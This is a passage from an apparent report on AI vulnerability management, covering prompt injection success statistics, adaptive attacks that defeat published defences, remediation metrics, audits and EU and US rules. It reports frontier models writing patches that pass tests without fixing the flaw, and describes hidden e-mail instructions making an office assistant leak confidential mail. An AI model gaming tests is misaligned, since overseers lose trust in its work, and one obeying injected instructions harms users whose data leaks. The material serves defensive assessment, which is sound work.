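Cutting the success rate of each e-mail from 10% to 2% hardly helps against someone who can send a hundred of them. The company can also limit the number of attempts. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal them early. If the company blocked the stranger after ten e-mails, the chance that at least one succeeds would drop from 87% to 18% without any change to the model.

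A test with no successes can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a success therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit.) At a rate of 1%, the stranger would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 10%, the company would need about 2,850 trials without a success.

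The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. It may well be much lower, but 129 trials are too few to establish that.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Real results differ, as figures for a benchmark of prompt injections show. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes measured success rates for one attempt and for 15, which the table compares with the formula:

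| Model | 1 attempt, measured | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20% |

The formula overestimates the risk here, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts succeed in the easy scenarios, where an early attempt may have worked, and keep failing in the hard ones. Similarly, a hundred copies of one e-mail sent to employees with the same settings may all fail for the same reason.

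Another assumption is that the tests resemble the real setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A supplier's excellent result for a coding tool is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant that reads mail will resist attack.

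### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from failure breaks all of these assumptions. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, the chance of success rises, and the successful wording may be unlike anything in the company's 300 clean trials.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences try to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. Both let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

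The gap isn't always that large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attackers' highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have large computing resources, but the stranger who writes to the office assistant may give up after an hour. Even so, neither study supports treating a low attack success rate on a fixed test as a measure of security against a determined attacker.

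A failed adaptive attack isn't conclusive either. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to retrain models against prompt injection, reports that an adaptive attack on its own defence failed. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence for the defence, because the attacking system had received no useful feedback to learn from. It claims robustness only against fixed attacks. A company that reports a mitigation's success rate should likewise state whether the testers knew about the defence and how long they had to get past it.

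### Measures of speed and backlog

Companies usually track their fixing with four measures:

- **Time to remediate** is the average time from finding a flaw to removing it.
- **Share closed on time** is the proportion of flaws that the company closes before their deadlines.
- **Backlog** is the number of flaws still open.
- **Recurrence** is the share of closed flaws that come back.

All four can look far too good if a company counts mitigations as fixes. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws in a quarter and gives itself 30 days to fix each one. Twelve are coding errors. It removes them in an average of 20 days, and meets the deadline for ten. The other eight are prompt injections, and for each one it adds a filter within two days and closes the ticket. The next month, new wordings get past three of the filters, and staff record them as three new flaws.

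| Measure | If filters count as fixes | If filters count as mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remediate | 12.8 days | 20 days for the coding errors; no figure yet for the rest |
| Share closed on time | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | 0 | 8, all with a mitigation |
| Recurrence | 0 of 20 | Attacks got past 3 of 8 mitigations |

Counting the prompt injections in the middle column makes the company look faster, since installing a filter takes less time than writing and testing a patch. A company is more tempted to count this way when a contract or a law sets the deadline. The recurrence figure is wrong because staff recorded each new wording of an injection as a separate flaw. Merging records by root cause would correct it.

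The 20-day average in the right-hand column leaves out the eight flaws that the company hasn't removed, so the company should also report how long those have been open.

A simple improvement is to record "mitigated" as a separate status. Fazelnia and colleagues include a status field in their proposed record for AI vulnerabilities, but their only example entries are "unresolved" and "patched". The company could use four statuses: open, mitigated, remediated and accepted. It could then measure time to mitigation separately, which is close to what Blakley recommends. Blakley told Zorz that patching faster is necessary but insufficient, and that a better question is how quickly a company can reduce its exposure while it waits for a fix. If the company found the flaw on 9 March and stopped the assistant from sending mail on 10 March, it mitigated the flaw in one day, a good result that it can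 report without claiming to have fixed the model.

### When the model changes

A mitigation that works today may stop working when the underlying model changes. Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. In ordinary software, it mostly catches bugs that programmers have accidentally reintroduced, but any update to a model can change how it responds to an attack, even if nobody worked on that behaviour.

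New models are usually better overall, but not in every respect. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, including prompt injection tests, and reported that its added safeguards closed the gap in practice. A customer would need to know whether those safeguards apply to the product it uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, when run as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which a company testing only for prompt injection would have missed.

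Updates can also affect defences that depend on written instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and gives advice on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models. If the office assistant asks for approval because its instructions tell it to, the company should retest this after each update. The model's behaviour matters much less if separate code holds the message until an employee clicks a button.

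The set of regression tests should include:

- the exact messages that worked before
- new wordings of the same attack, because the supplier may have trained the model to resist only the wording in the report
- ordinary tasks, to make sure that a defence hasn't made the assistant useless
- attempts to get round each mitigation, such as a message that tries to make an employee approve it without reading.

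Some updates arrive without notice. A customer that can choose the model version can keep the old one until it has tested the new one. A customer of a finished product can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates, and can run the same tests on a schedule. Blakley's team at Bellini Capital also tests for silent model updates, according to Zorz.

Because results vary by chance, the company has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Suppose the hidden message worked 2% of the time after the last update, and the company sends it 100 times every night to a test mailbox. If the company investigates whenever six or more attempts succeed, it will have a false alarm about once every two months. If an update brings the rate back up to 10%, the company has a 94% chance of noticing on the first night. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the chance is about 21%, so the company would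 need to send more messages each night or keep repeating the test, which would probably reveal the change within a week or two.

The results can change because the supplier replaced the model or changed its own instructions or filters, or because somebody at the company edited a setting. The company needs to retest its mitigations in each case.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Capacity is how much work a team can do in a given time, and maturity is how well developed its practices are. A team that receives 40 valid reports a month and can fix 30 will add 120 reports to its backlog in a year, even if it records, ranks and retests every flaw perfectly. A large but disorganised team might keep up with reports but fix the wrong flaws first.

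Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, provides an example from ordinary software. It gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Patrick Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger for the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, the project had 37,966 findings. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software.

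Most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has checked. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched vulnerabilities out of 5,087 reported, so the share fixed is either about 4% or about 12%, depending on the source. The sources may differ because Anthropic updates the ledger only in infrequent batches, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) mentions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. A vulnerability can also count as patched when users have not installed the patch.

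Even with the higher figure, vulnerabilities have clearly been found faster than they have been fixed. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings, or about 17%, and checking the rest is a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November, according to Poireault. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were of low severity. The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how mature the maintainers' practices are, since even a very well-run project could struggle with many reports at once.

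AI could also write the patches, but tickets may then be closed without the flaws being fixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious and complex flaws in ordinary software. The models' overall success rate was low. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws aren't typical of a company's backlog, but the study is a good reason to have each patch verified by someone who didn't write it.

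An organisation can also find AI flaws faster than it can fix them. An automated red team might find 50 messages in a night that make an assistant leak data by email, while the company has only one administrator who can change the assistant's settings. That administrator could not realistically write 50 filters, but removing the assistant's permission to send mail would stop all 50 leaks at once. Fixing root causes can therefore partly make up for a lack of capacity. An assessor should still compare the number of flaws found each month with the number resolved, and report this alongside the maturity level.

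### What a top level should require

The top levels of older scales reward deadlines that improve with experience and good measurements of the process. These are still useful for code, but a company could meet them by closing prompt injections quickly with weak filters. For AI vulnerabilities, a defensible top level would require that the organisation:

- records remediated, mitigated and accepted flaws separately, with a named owner and a review date for every flaw that remains
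- measures how often an attack still works after a mitigation, and gives the number of trials and the kind of attacker the testers imitated
- has people who know how a defence works try to get past it
- protects against serious harm with at least one control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement
- repeats its tests after every known change, and on a schedule to catch changes it hasn't heard about
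- decides in advance what result would make it withdraw a feature, and gives somebody the authority to do so
- has enough people to keep up with serious findings, or stops adding AI systems until it does.

An assessor could check most of this for the office assistant in an afternoon by reading the flaw's record, looking at the latest test results and asking the administrator to show that the assistant can't send mail.

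The top level of a maturity model shouldn't require an empty backlog. No company can currently remove every weakness from a language model, so a company could only meet that requirement by relabelling its flaws or by no longer looking for them. The company with the office assistant could reach the top level with the hidden-message flaw still on its register, marked as mitigated and with a date set for the next test.

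## Assessment schedules, audits and shared standards

A maturity grade describes an organisation as it was on the day of the assessment. A customer may read the grade ten months later without knowing who gave it or what the assessor looked at.

### How quickly a grade goes out of date

The Cloud Security Alliance considers yearly reassessment against its maturity model reasonable, given how fast companies are adopting AI. It suggests that larger or riskier programmes also check their most important gaps every quarter.

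Suppose the company with the office assistant assesses itself on 1 April. The assistant is its only AI agent, and it can write drafts but not send them. On the SANS question about agents, the company gives itself a 3, because the assistant has its own credentials, limited access and a documented owner. The next twelve months go like this:

| Date | What happens | What this does to the April result |
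|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The supplier moves the assistant to a new model | The test results on file are for a model the company no longer uses |
| 15 June | An administrator lets the assistant send mail, but only to people the employee has written to before | A confidential thread can leak again, to anyone who has ever had a reply |
| 1 September | The documented owner leaves, and nobody takes over | The company no longer qualifies for a 3 |
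| 1 April | The next yearly assessment | The company discovers all three changes |

The company shows its customers a score of 3 for seven months after it stopped qualifying for one. The June change is the most dangerous, but it might not have lowered the score, since the assistant's access is still limited and documented. A quarterly check on priority gaps could also miss it, because the company had already closed the gap around permission to send mail by April, so it wasn't on the list.

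A simple model shows how much the interval matters. If relevant changes happen at random, on average λ times a year, and the company reassesses everything every T years, the grade will be up to date for an average share of (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) of the time:

| Full reassessment | 4 changes a year | 12 changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 25% | 8% |
| Every quarter | 63% | 32% |
| Every month | 85% | 63% |

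Few companies could afford a full reassessment every month. A cheaper method is to use triggers, which are events that make the company reassess the affected part of its grade immediately. The most useful ones for AI systems are probably:

- a new model version, after which the company repeats its attack tests and checks every mitigation that depends on the model's behaviour
- a new tool or permission, after which it ranks the system's open flaws again
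- an incident, after which it asks which answers in the last assessment should have revealed the problem.

If there are four changes a year and triggers catch three of them, only one goes unnoticed until the yearly review. The grade is then up to date 63% of the time, the same as with a full reassessment every quarter.

Triggers don't work for changes nobody hears about, such as a silent model update, or for gradual ones, such as a red team getting a little less time every month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors of AI developers examine slow-moving areas such as governance and safety culture periodically and in depth, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. It warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

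Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. The office assistant's entry for 1 April could read "3, as long as the assistant has an owner, runs on the March model and cannot send mail". That entry would have lapsed on 4 May. Marking it "not assessed" would be better than lowering the score automatically, because the new model might be an improvement.

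### Five kinds of assessor

A grade also depends on who gives it. In rough order of independence, the main kinds of assessor are:

| Assessor | What they normally see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Whatever its staff know or look up | The organisation, in staff time |
| A customer with a questionnaire | The supplier's answers, and any evidence the customer asks for | Both, in staff time |
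| A hired appraiser | Documents and interviews, compared with a maturity model | The organisation under appraisal |
| An accredited certification body | Documents, records and interviews, compared with a standard | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| An outside auditor with access to systems | All of these and the systems themselves | Usually the audited company |

(Outside ratings of AI developers, such as the AI Safety Index, don't fit neatly here because they rely so much on what companies publish.)

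An independent assessor may see less than the company's own staff, who can look at everything but may want a good grade. A customer, for example, has no reason to inflate a supplier's grade but sees very little.

Self-assessments vary widely in effort. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that a company first spend 30 minutes comparing its practices in all twelve categories with the Alliance's descriptions of the levels. The company then looks more closely at each objective in the categories it wants to improve. Both exercises produce a score from 1 to 5, so a company that publishes its score should say which exercise it used.

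A supplier answers the Alliance's AI questionnaire itself, but people outside the company read the answers. Completing the questionnaire is also part of the privacy, compliance and audit category in the Alliance's maturity model, so a supplier may get some credit towards its maturity grade just for filling it in.

### Paid appraisals and certificates

In 2026 the CMMI Institute launched an AI version of CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model of 1993. The institute belongs to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, which describes the CMMI AI Maturity model as an expansion of CMMI. All 31 of CMMI's practice areas now have some AI content, and nearly half of the individual practices have AI-specific additions. The model groups this material into eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and "virtual", which covers remote collaboration.

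The model comes with its own appraisal and a certification for lead appraisers, who run the appraisals. A company that wants a result hires an appraisal team, which reviews documents and interviews staff. This improves on self-assessment because the appraisers are trained and can lose their certification. However, they still work for a client who hopes for a high level and can hire another team next time if disappointed.

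More than 25 experts developed the AI content, and 100 companies commented on it. IBM Consulting sponsored the working group and was also one of the three organisations evaluated in the pilot. Even if the evaluation was impartial, this makes the pilot weaker evidence that the model would suit a company that had no part in designing it. ISACA describes the security domain as the secure use of AI platforms and tools. A good result for "secure use" might rest on staff training and access rules, so a customer interested in flaws in the office assistant would have to ask what the appraisers examined.

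Certification works differently, because its result is a pass or a fail. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. It covers much more than security. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard overlaps with the governance and procedural categories of the Alliance's maturity model, for instance on leadership, staff competence and the life cycle of AI systems.

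A company pays a certification body to audit it against the standard. If the certification body is accredited, a separate organisation has checked that it is competent to carry out such audits. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, so the audits happen at set intervals, much like maturity assessments.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working management system, not that any particular product resists attack. The office assistant's supplier could use a well-run risk assessment process to consider hidden instructions in e-mail, and decide to accept the risk. An auditor would find the assessment, the decision and the manager's signature in order. Customers should also read the scope on the certificate, since a company can certify only one department or product line.

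### Audits with access to the systems

Brundage and colleagues want a stronger kind of audit for frontier developers, whose AI is at most a year behind the best available. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security against information that isn't public. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
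|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing from outside, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the systems' internals, with logs and interviews | Negligence; test results picked because they look good | Problems in places the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
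| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat |

These levels are easy to confuse with maturity levels, but an AAL describes how confident an auditor is in the conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. A developer with poor vulnerability handling could therefore have an AAL-2 report when one with excellent practices has only an AAL-1 report. "Level 2" in a supplier's brochure could refer to either kind of level, so readers need to check which.

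For vulnerability management, the biggest improvement is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. They can switch some safety filters on and off, so they could measure how often a model follows hidden instructions with and without a filter. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, read about past incidents and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using, which addresses the first problem in the office assistant's timeline.

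Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. That is too much to spend on one company's mail assistant, but it is modest for the developer of the underlying model, and every company that builds on the model could use the results. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

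The audited company usually pays for an audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardise contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

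European Union law offers another way to weaken this incentive. For certain high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and the Commission entrusts the work to an approved assessment body. The provider pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. The body has less reason to please the provider because the provider can't dismiss it.

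### How a standard differs from a maturity model

A standard lists requirements, and a system or organisation either meets each one or doesn't. Unlike a maturity model, it leaves out intermediate practices, such as reconciling three sources by hand, that only show how far a company has progressed.

Shared standards help because different assessors then check for the same things. A customer can cite a requirement by number in a contract, and any two suppliers that meet it have met the same criteria. A maturity model is more useful for planning, especially for a company that would fail most of a standard's requirements and needs to know where to start.

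OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 testable requirements in twelve chapters. One is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Version 1.0 is the latest stable version, and OWASP is working on a small update. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP advises including the version when citing one, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3".

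AISVS also has three levels, but these depend on how much protection a system needs. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The office assistant reads confidential mail, so it should meet Level 2 regardless of the company's experience.

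The OWASP standard is strong on the technical side of vulnerability work, with chapters on input validation, agent security, adversarial robustness, monitoring and control of model changes. It has no chapter on receiving reports, ranking flaws or fixing them by a deadline, and OWASP deliberately leaves governance and risk management to other frameworks. A system could therefore meet all 191 requirements at release even if its supplier has nobody to handle vulnerability reports.

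*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, comes closer to covering the whole process. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 as a European Standard, EN 304 223, and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Its thirteen principles run from secure design to end of life, and for each one it indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible. This helps when a deployer, a supplier and a developer each control part of a system like the office assistant.

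Principle 11 of ETSI's baseline covers "regular security updates, patches and mitigations". Including mitigations suits AI, where a patch may never come. Principle 9 covers testing, Principle 12 covers monitoring the system's behaviour, and the introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms. ETSI doesn't define any levels, so a company that does far more than the baseline gets no higher rating.

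NIST's third text, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies already use. These outcomes include identifying and recording vulnerabilities and having a process for dealing with reports from outsiders. A company that already organises its security work around the framework could add AI flaws without starting again.

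NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has renamed the project, replacing the draft's "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so finding all the material may require searching for both names. The next step is an "initial public draft", so the current wording could still change.

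### What the law requires

Maturity models and the standards above are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. Three sets of legal rules matter most here:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 |
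| EU AI Act, security of stand-alone high-risk systems | Mainly their providers | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, security of high-risk AI built into regulated products | Mainly their providers | From 2 August 2028 |
| CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Issued 10 June 2026 |

Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market before the Act's other duties begin.

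Suppose the office assistant is within the Act's scope, and its supplier learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that somebody has used hidden instructions to steal a customer's mail. The supplier must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, describing the flaw in general terms and what customers can do about it. If it adds an approval step on Friday, it must send a final report within 14 days of doing so. The theft would probably also count as a severe incident, which has the same first two deadlines but requires a final report within a month of the second notification.

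Article 14 starts the 14 days when "a corrective or mitigating measure" is available, although the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting mentions only a "corrective measure". The difference matters for AI because a supplier could otherwise put off its final report while waiting for a model that never follows hidden instructions. The approval step is a mitigating measure, so the 14 days start once it is available.

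Companies have until December 2027 to prepare for the rest of the Act. Manufacturers will then need a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact point that isn't limited to automated tools. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. The Act's list of vulnerability-handling requirements, reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), begins with identifying and documenting a product's vulnerabilities and components.

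A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maker and "address and remediate" the vulnerability. If a language model counts as a component, manufacturers could not strictly meet this duty for prompt injection, because no supplier can currently remediate a model's weakness to it. Regulators might accept mitigations around the model, but companies would be wise to record why they consider those sufficient.

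Many AI products may also fall outside the Act. It covers a cloud service if the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. It doesn't cover cloud services that somebody else designs and develops independently, or websites that don't support a product. The Act probably covers an assistant that customers install and that relies on the supplier's own server. An assistant that exists only as a website may instead come under a separate EU directive on network security, which applies to cloud providers above a certain size.

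The company that uses the office assistant has no reporting duty under Article 14, because it isn't the manufacturer. This could change if it made a substantial modification, such as connecting the assistant to new tools, and then offered the result to others. It would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the part it had changed, or for the whole product if the change affected the whole product's security.

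The AI Act's security requirements apply to fewer systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. An office assistant that summarises mail isn't normally high-risk, though one used to screen job applicants could be. The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay will give the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate cybersecurity duty since August 2025.

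The law uses triggers here too. A high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer could therefore avoid the requirements by leaving an old design alone, which is a poor incentive for security. It is also unclear whether a new model or permission would count as a significant change.

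In the United States, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which replaces two older directives, sets the deadlines by which federal civilian agencies must fix vulnerabilities. The deadline for each flaw depends partly on three questions close to those in CISA's SSVC: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the answers for every CVE ID. Each agency answers a fourth question itself: whether the public can reach the vulnerable system. Agencies can put off low-risk flaws to concentrate on urgent ones.

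This works well for a flaw like the one in the office assistant's mail connector, provided it has a CVE ID, but less well for the hidden-message flaw. If an agency built the assistant for its own staff, the flaw has no CVE ID, so CISA publishes no answers and the catalogue can't include it. The question about public access is also hard to answer, because the assistant has no public web page but anyone can reach it by e-mail. An agency that wants to treat the flaw as urgent may have to make that decision itself.

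The directive affects some companies indirectly. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), it doesn't bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts to make sure contractors can help them comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made its new vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match the directive. A supplier that sells a hosted assistant to US agencies may therefore be affected by the change before any maturity assessment covers it.

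### Whether a maturity level counts as compliance

None of these laws accepts a maturity level as proof of compliance. Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act lists what makes regulators presume that a product complies:

- harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards don't arrive in time
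- certificates and statements of conformity under a European cybersecurity certification scheme.

The AI Act also relies on harmonised standards. A high-risk system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act meets the AI Act's security requirement if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's formal declaration demonstrates the necessary protection. CISA's directive doesn't give agencies credit for good practices in general, because compliance depends on whether they fix each flaw by the deadline.

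ETSI's standard doesn't automatically give a presumption of compliance. A European Standard does so only once the EU has published a reference to it under the relevant law, and ETSI cites the AI Act only as background. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the presumption by itself either. ISACA lists "verifying regulatory compliance requirements" among the benefits of its AI maturity model, which is fair if it means that an appraisal can help a company find gaps and collect documents, but an appraisal result isn't legal proof of compliance.

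The Cyber Resilience Act does refer to levels in one place, where it allows the Commission to require certificates for some critical products at an assurance level of at least "substantial". Like an AAL, this level describes how thoroughly somebody checked the product, not how mature the manufacturer is.

A maturity assessment can still save work. A company that keeps a register with owners and dates already has much of the documentation that the Act requires, and one that has practised its incident process is more likely to meet a 24-hour deadline. Public buyers may also find a grade informative, because Article 5 requires EU countries to consider a manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities when they buy products. A supplier could offer its grade as partial evidence of that ability, and the buyer should then ask when the assessment was done, who did it and what has changed since.

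## Whether a higher level means fewer exploitable vulnerabilities

A customer who picks a supplier at Level 4 over one at Level 2 probably expects the Level 4 supplier's AI to be harder to attack. That conclusion is only safe if four premises hold:

- The answers behind the grade are true.
- The graded practices cover the AI systems that an attacker would choose.
- The practices reduce the number of exploitable flaws.
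- The reduction lasts until the next assessment.

If the customer were 80% sure of each premise and the premises were independent, it would be only 41% sure that all four hold. The premises are probably linked, since a company that answers carelessly may also keep a careless inventory. The true figure would therefore be somewhat higher, but the customer would still need evidence for each premise.

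### Whether the answers are true

Cycode argues that self-assessment fails when companies don't know about all the AI they have. It cites Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026* (2026), a survey in which 90% of organisations claim visibility into their AI, while 59% confirm or suspect that staff use unapproved AI tools. Purple Book Community, a network of security leaders, produced the survey with the security vendor ArmorCode and questioned more than 650 security leaders in North America and Europe between December 2025 and February 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

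The two figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company that monitors its network closely will notice unapproved tools and can truthfully report both visibility and unapproved use. A better comparison starts with the 86% of respondents who claim a complete AI inventory, 57% of whom also admit to unapproved AI. Any who only suspect it can't know that their inventory is complete.

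A customer can still learn something from a company's claim to have a complete inventory, because companies that make this claim are somewhat less likely to admit to unapproved AI. Even so, 57% of them do. The figure for all respondents is 59%, so it must be roughly 70% for those that don't claim a complete inventory.

Other vendors report similar contrasts, among them CultureAI's *The State of Enterprise AI Usage*, Neon Cyber and ManageEngine:

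| Survey | Confident answer | Awkward answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purple Book Community | 86% claim a complete AI inventory | 59% confirm or suspect unapproved AI |
| CultureAI | 72% believe they have full visibility into AI use | 65% still find unauthorised AI |
| Neon Cyber | 70% of security and IT leaders claim to see individual events in AI tools | 59% confirmed an AI-related incident in the past 12 months |
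| ManageEngine | 91% of organisations claim to have AI policies | 70% of IT leaders have found unauthorised AI use |

These companies sell security or IT products, so they benefit when customers doubt their own controls. The awkward answers also aren't always evidence that a claim is false, because a company with no visibility probably could not have confirmed an incident.

A company could get quite different grades from two maturity models that word the same question differently. In Cycode's survey of 400 organisations, 19% claimed complete visibility into where and how they use AI, compared with 90% who claimed visibility in the Purple Book survey. The word "complete" and the choice of respondents probably explain much of this gap.

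The grade also depends on who answers the questions. Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals and found that 29% of senior executives in the US thought their organisation had AI risk under control, but only 7% of the mid-level staff who manage that risk agreed. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Help Net Security's *Measuring AI use becomes a business requirement* describes a Larridin survey that found a 16-point gap between executives' and directors' views of AI visibility. A company that wants an accurate grade should have the office assistant's administrator answer the questions about the assistant's permissions.

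Most of this evidence compares one statement with another, not with a search of the company's network. It gives good reason to doubt self-reported grades, but a customer can't use it to work out how many of them are wrong.

### Plans and practice in the 2024 survey

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* reports an early survey that covered plans separately from measures in use. Senior executives at 1,000 companies, each with annual revenue of at least $500 million, answered it in February and March 2024. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because many companies had hardly begun to use AI agents then.

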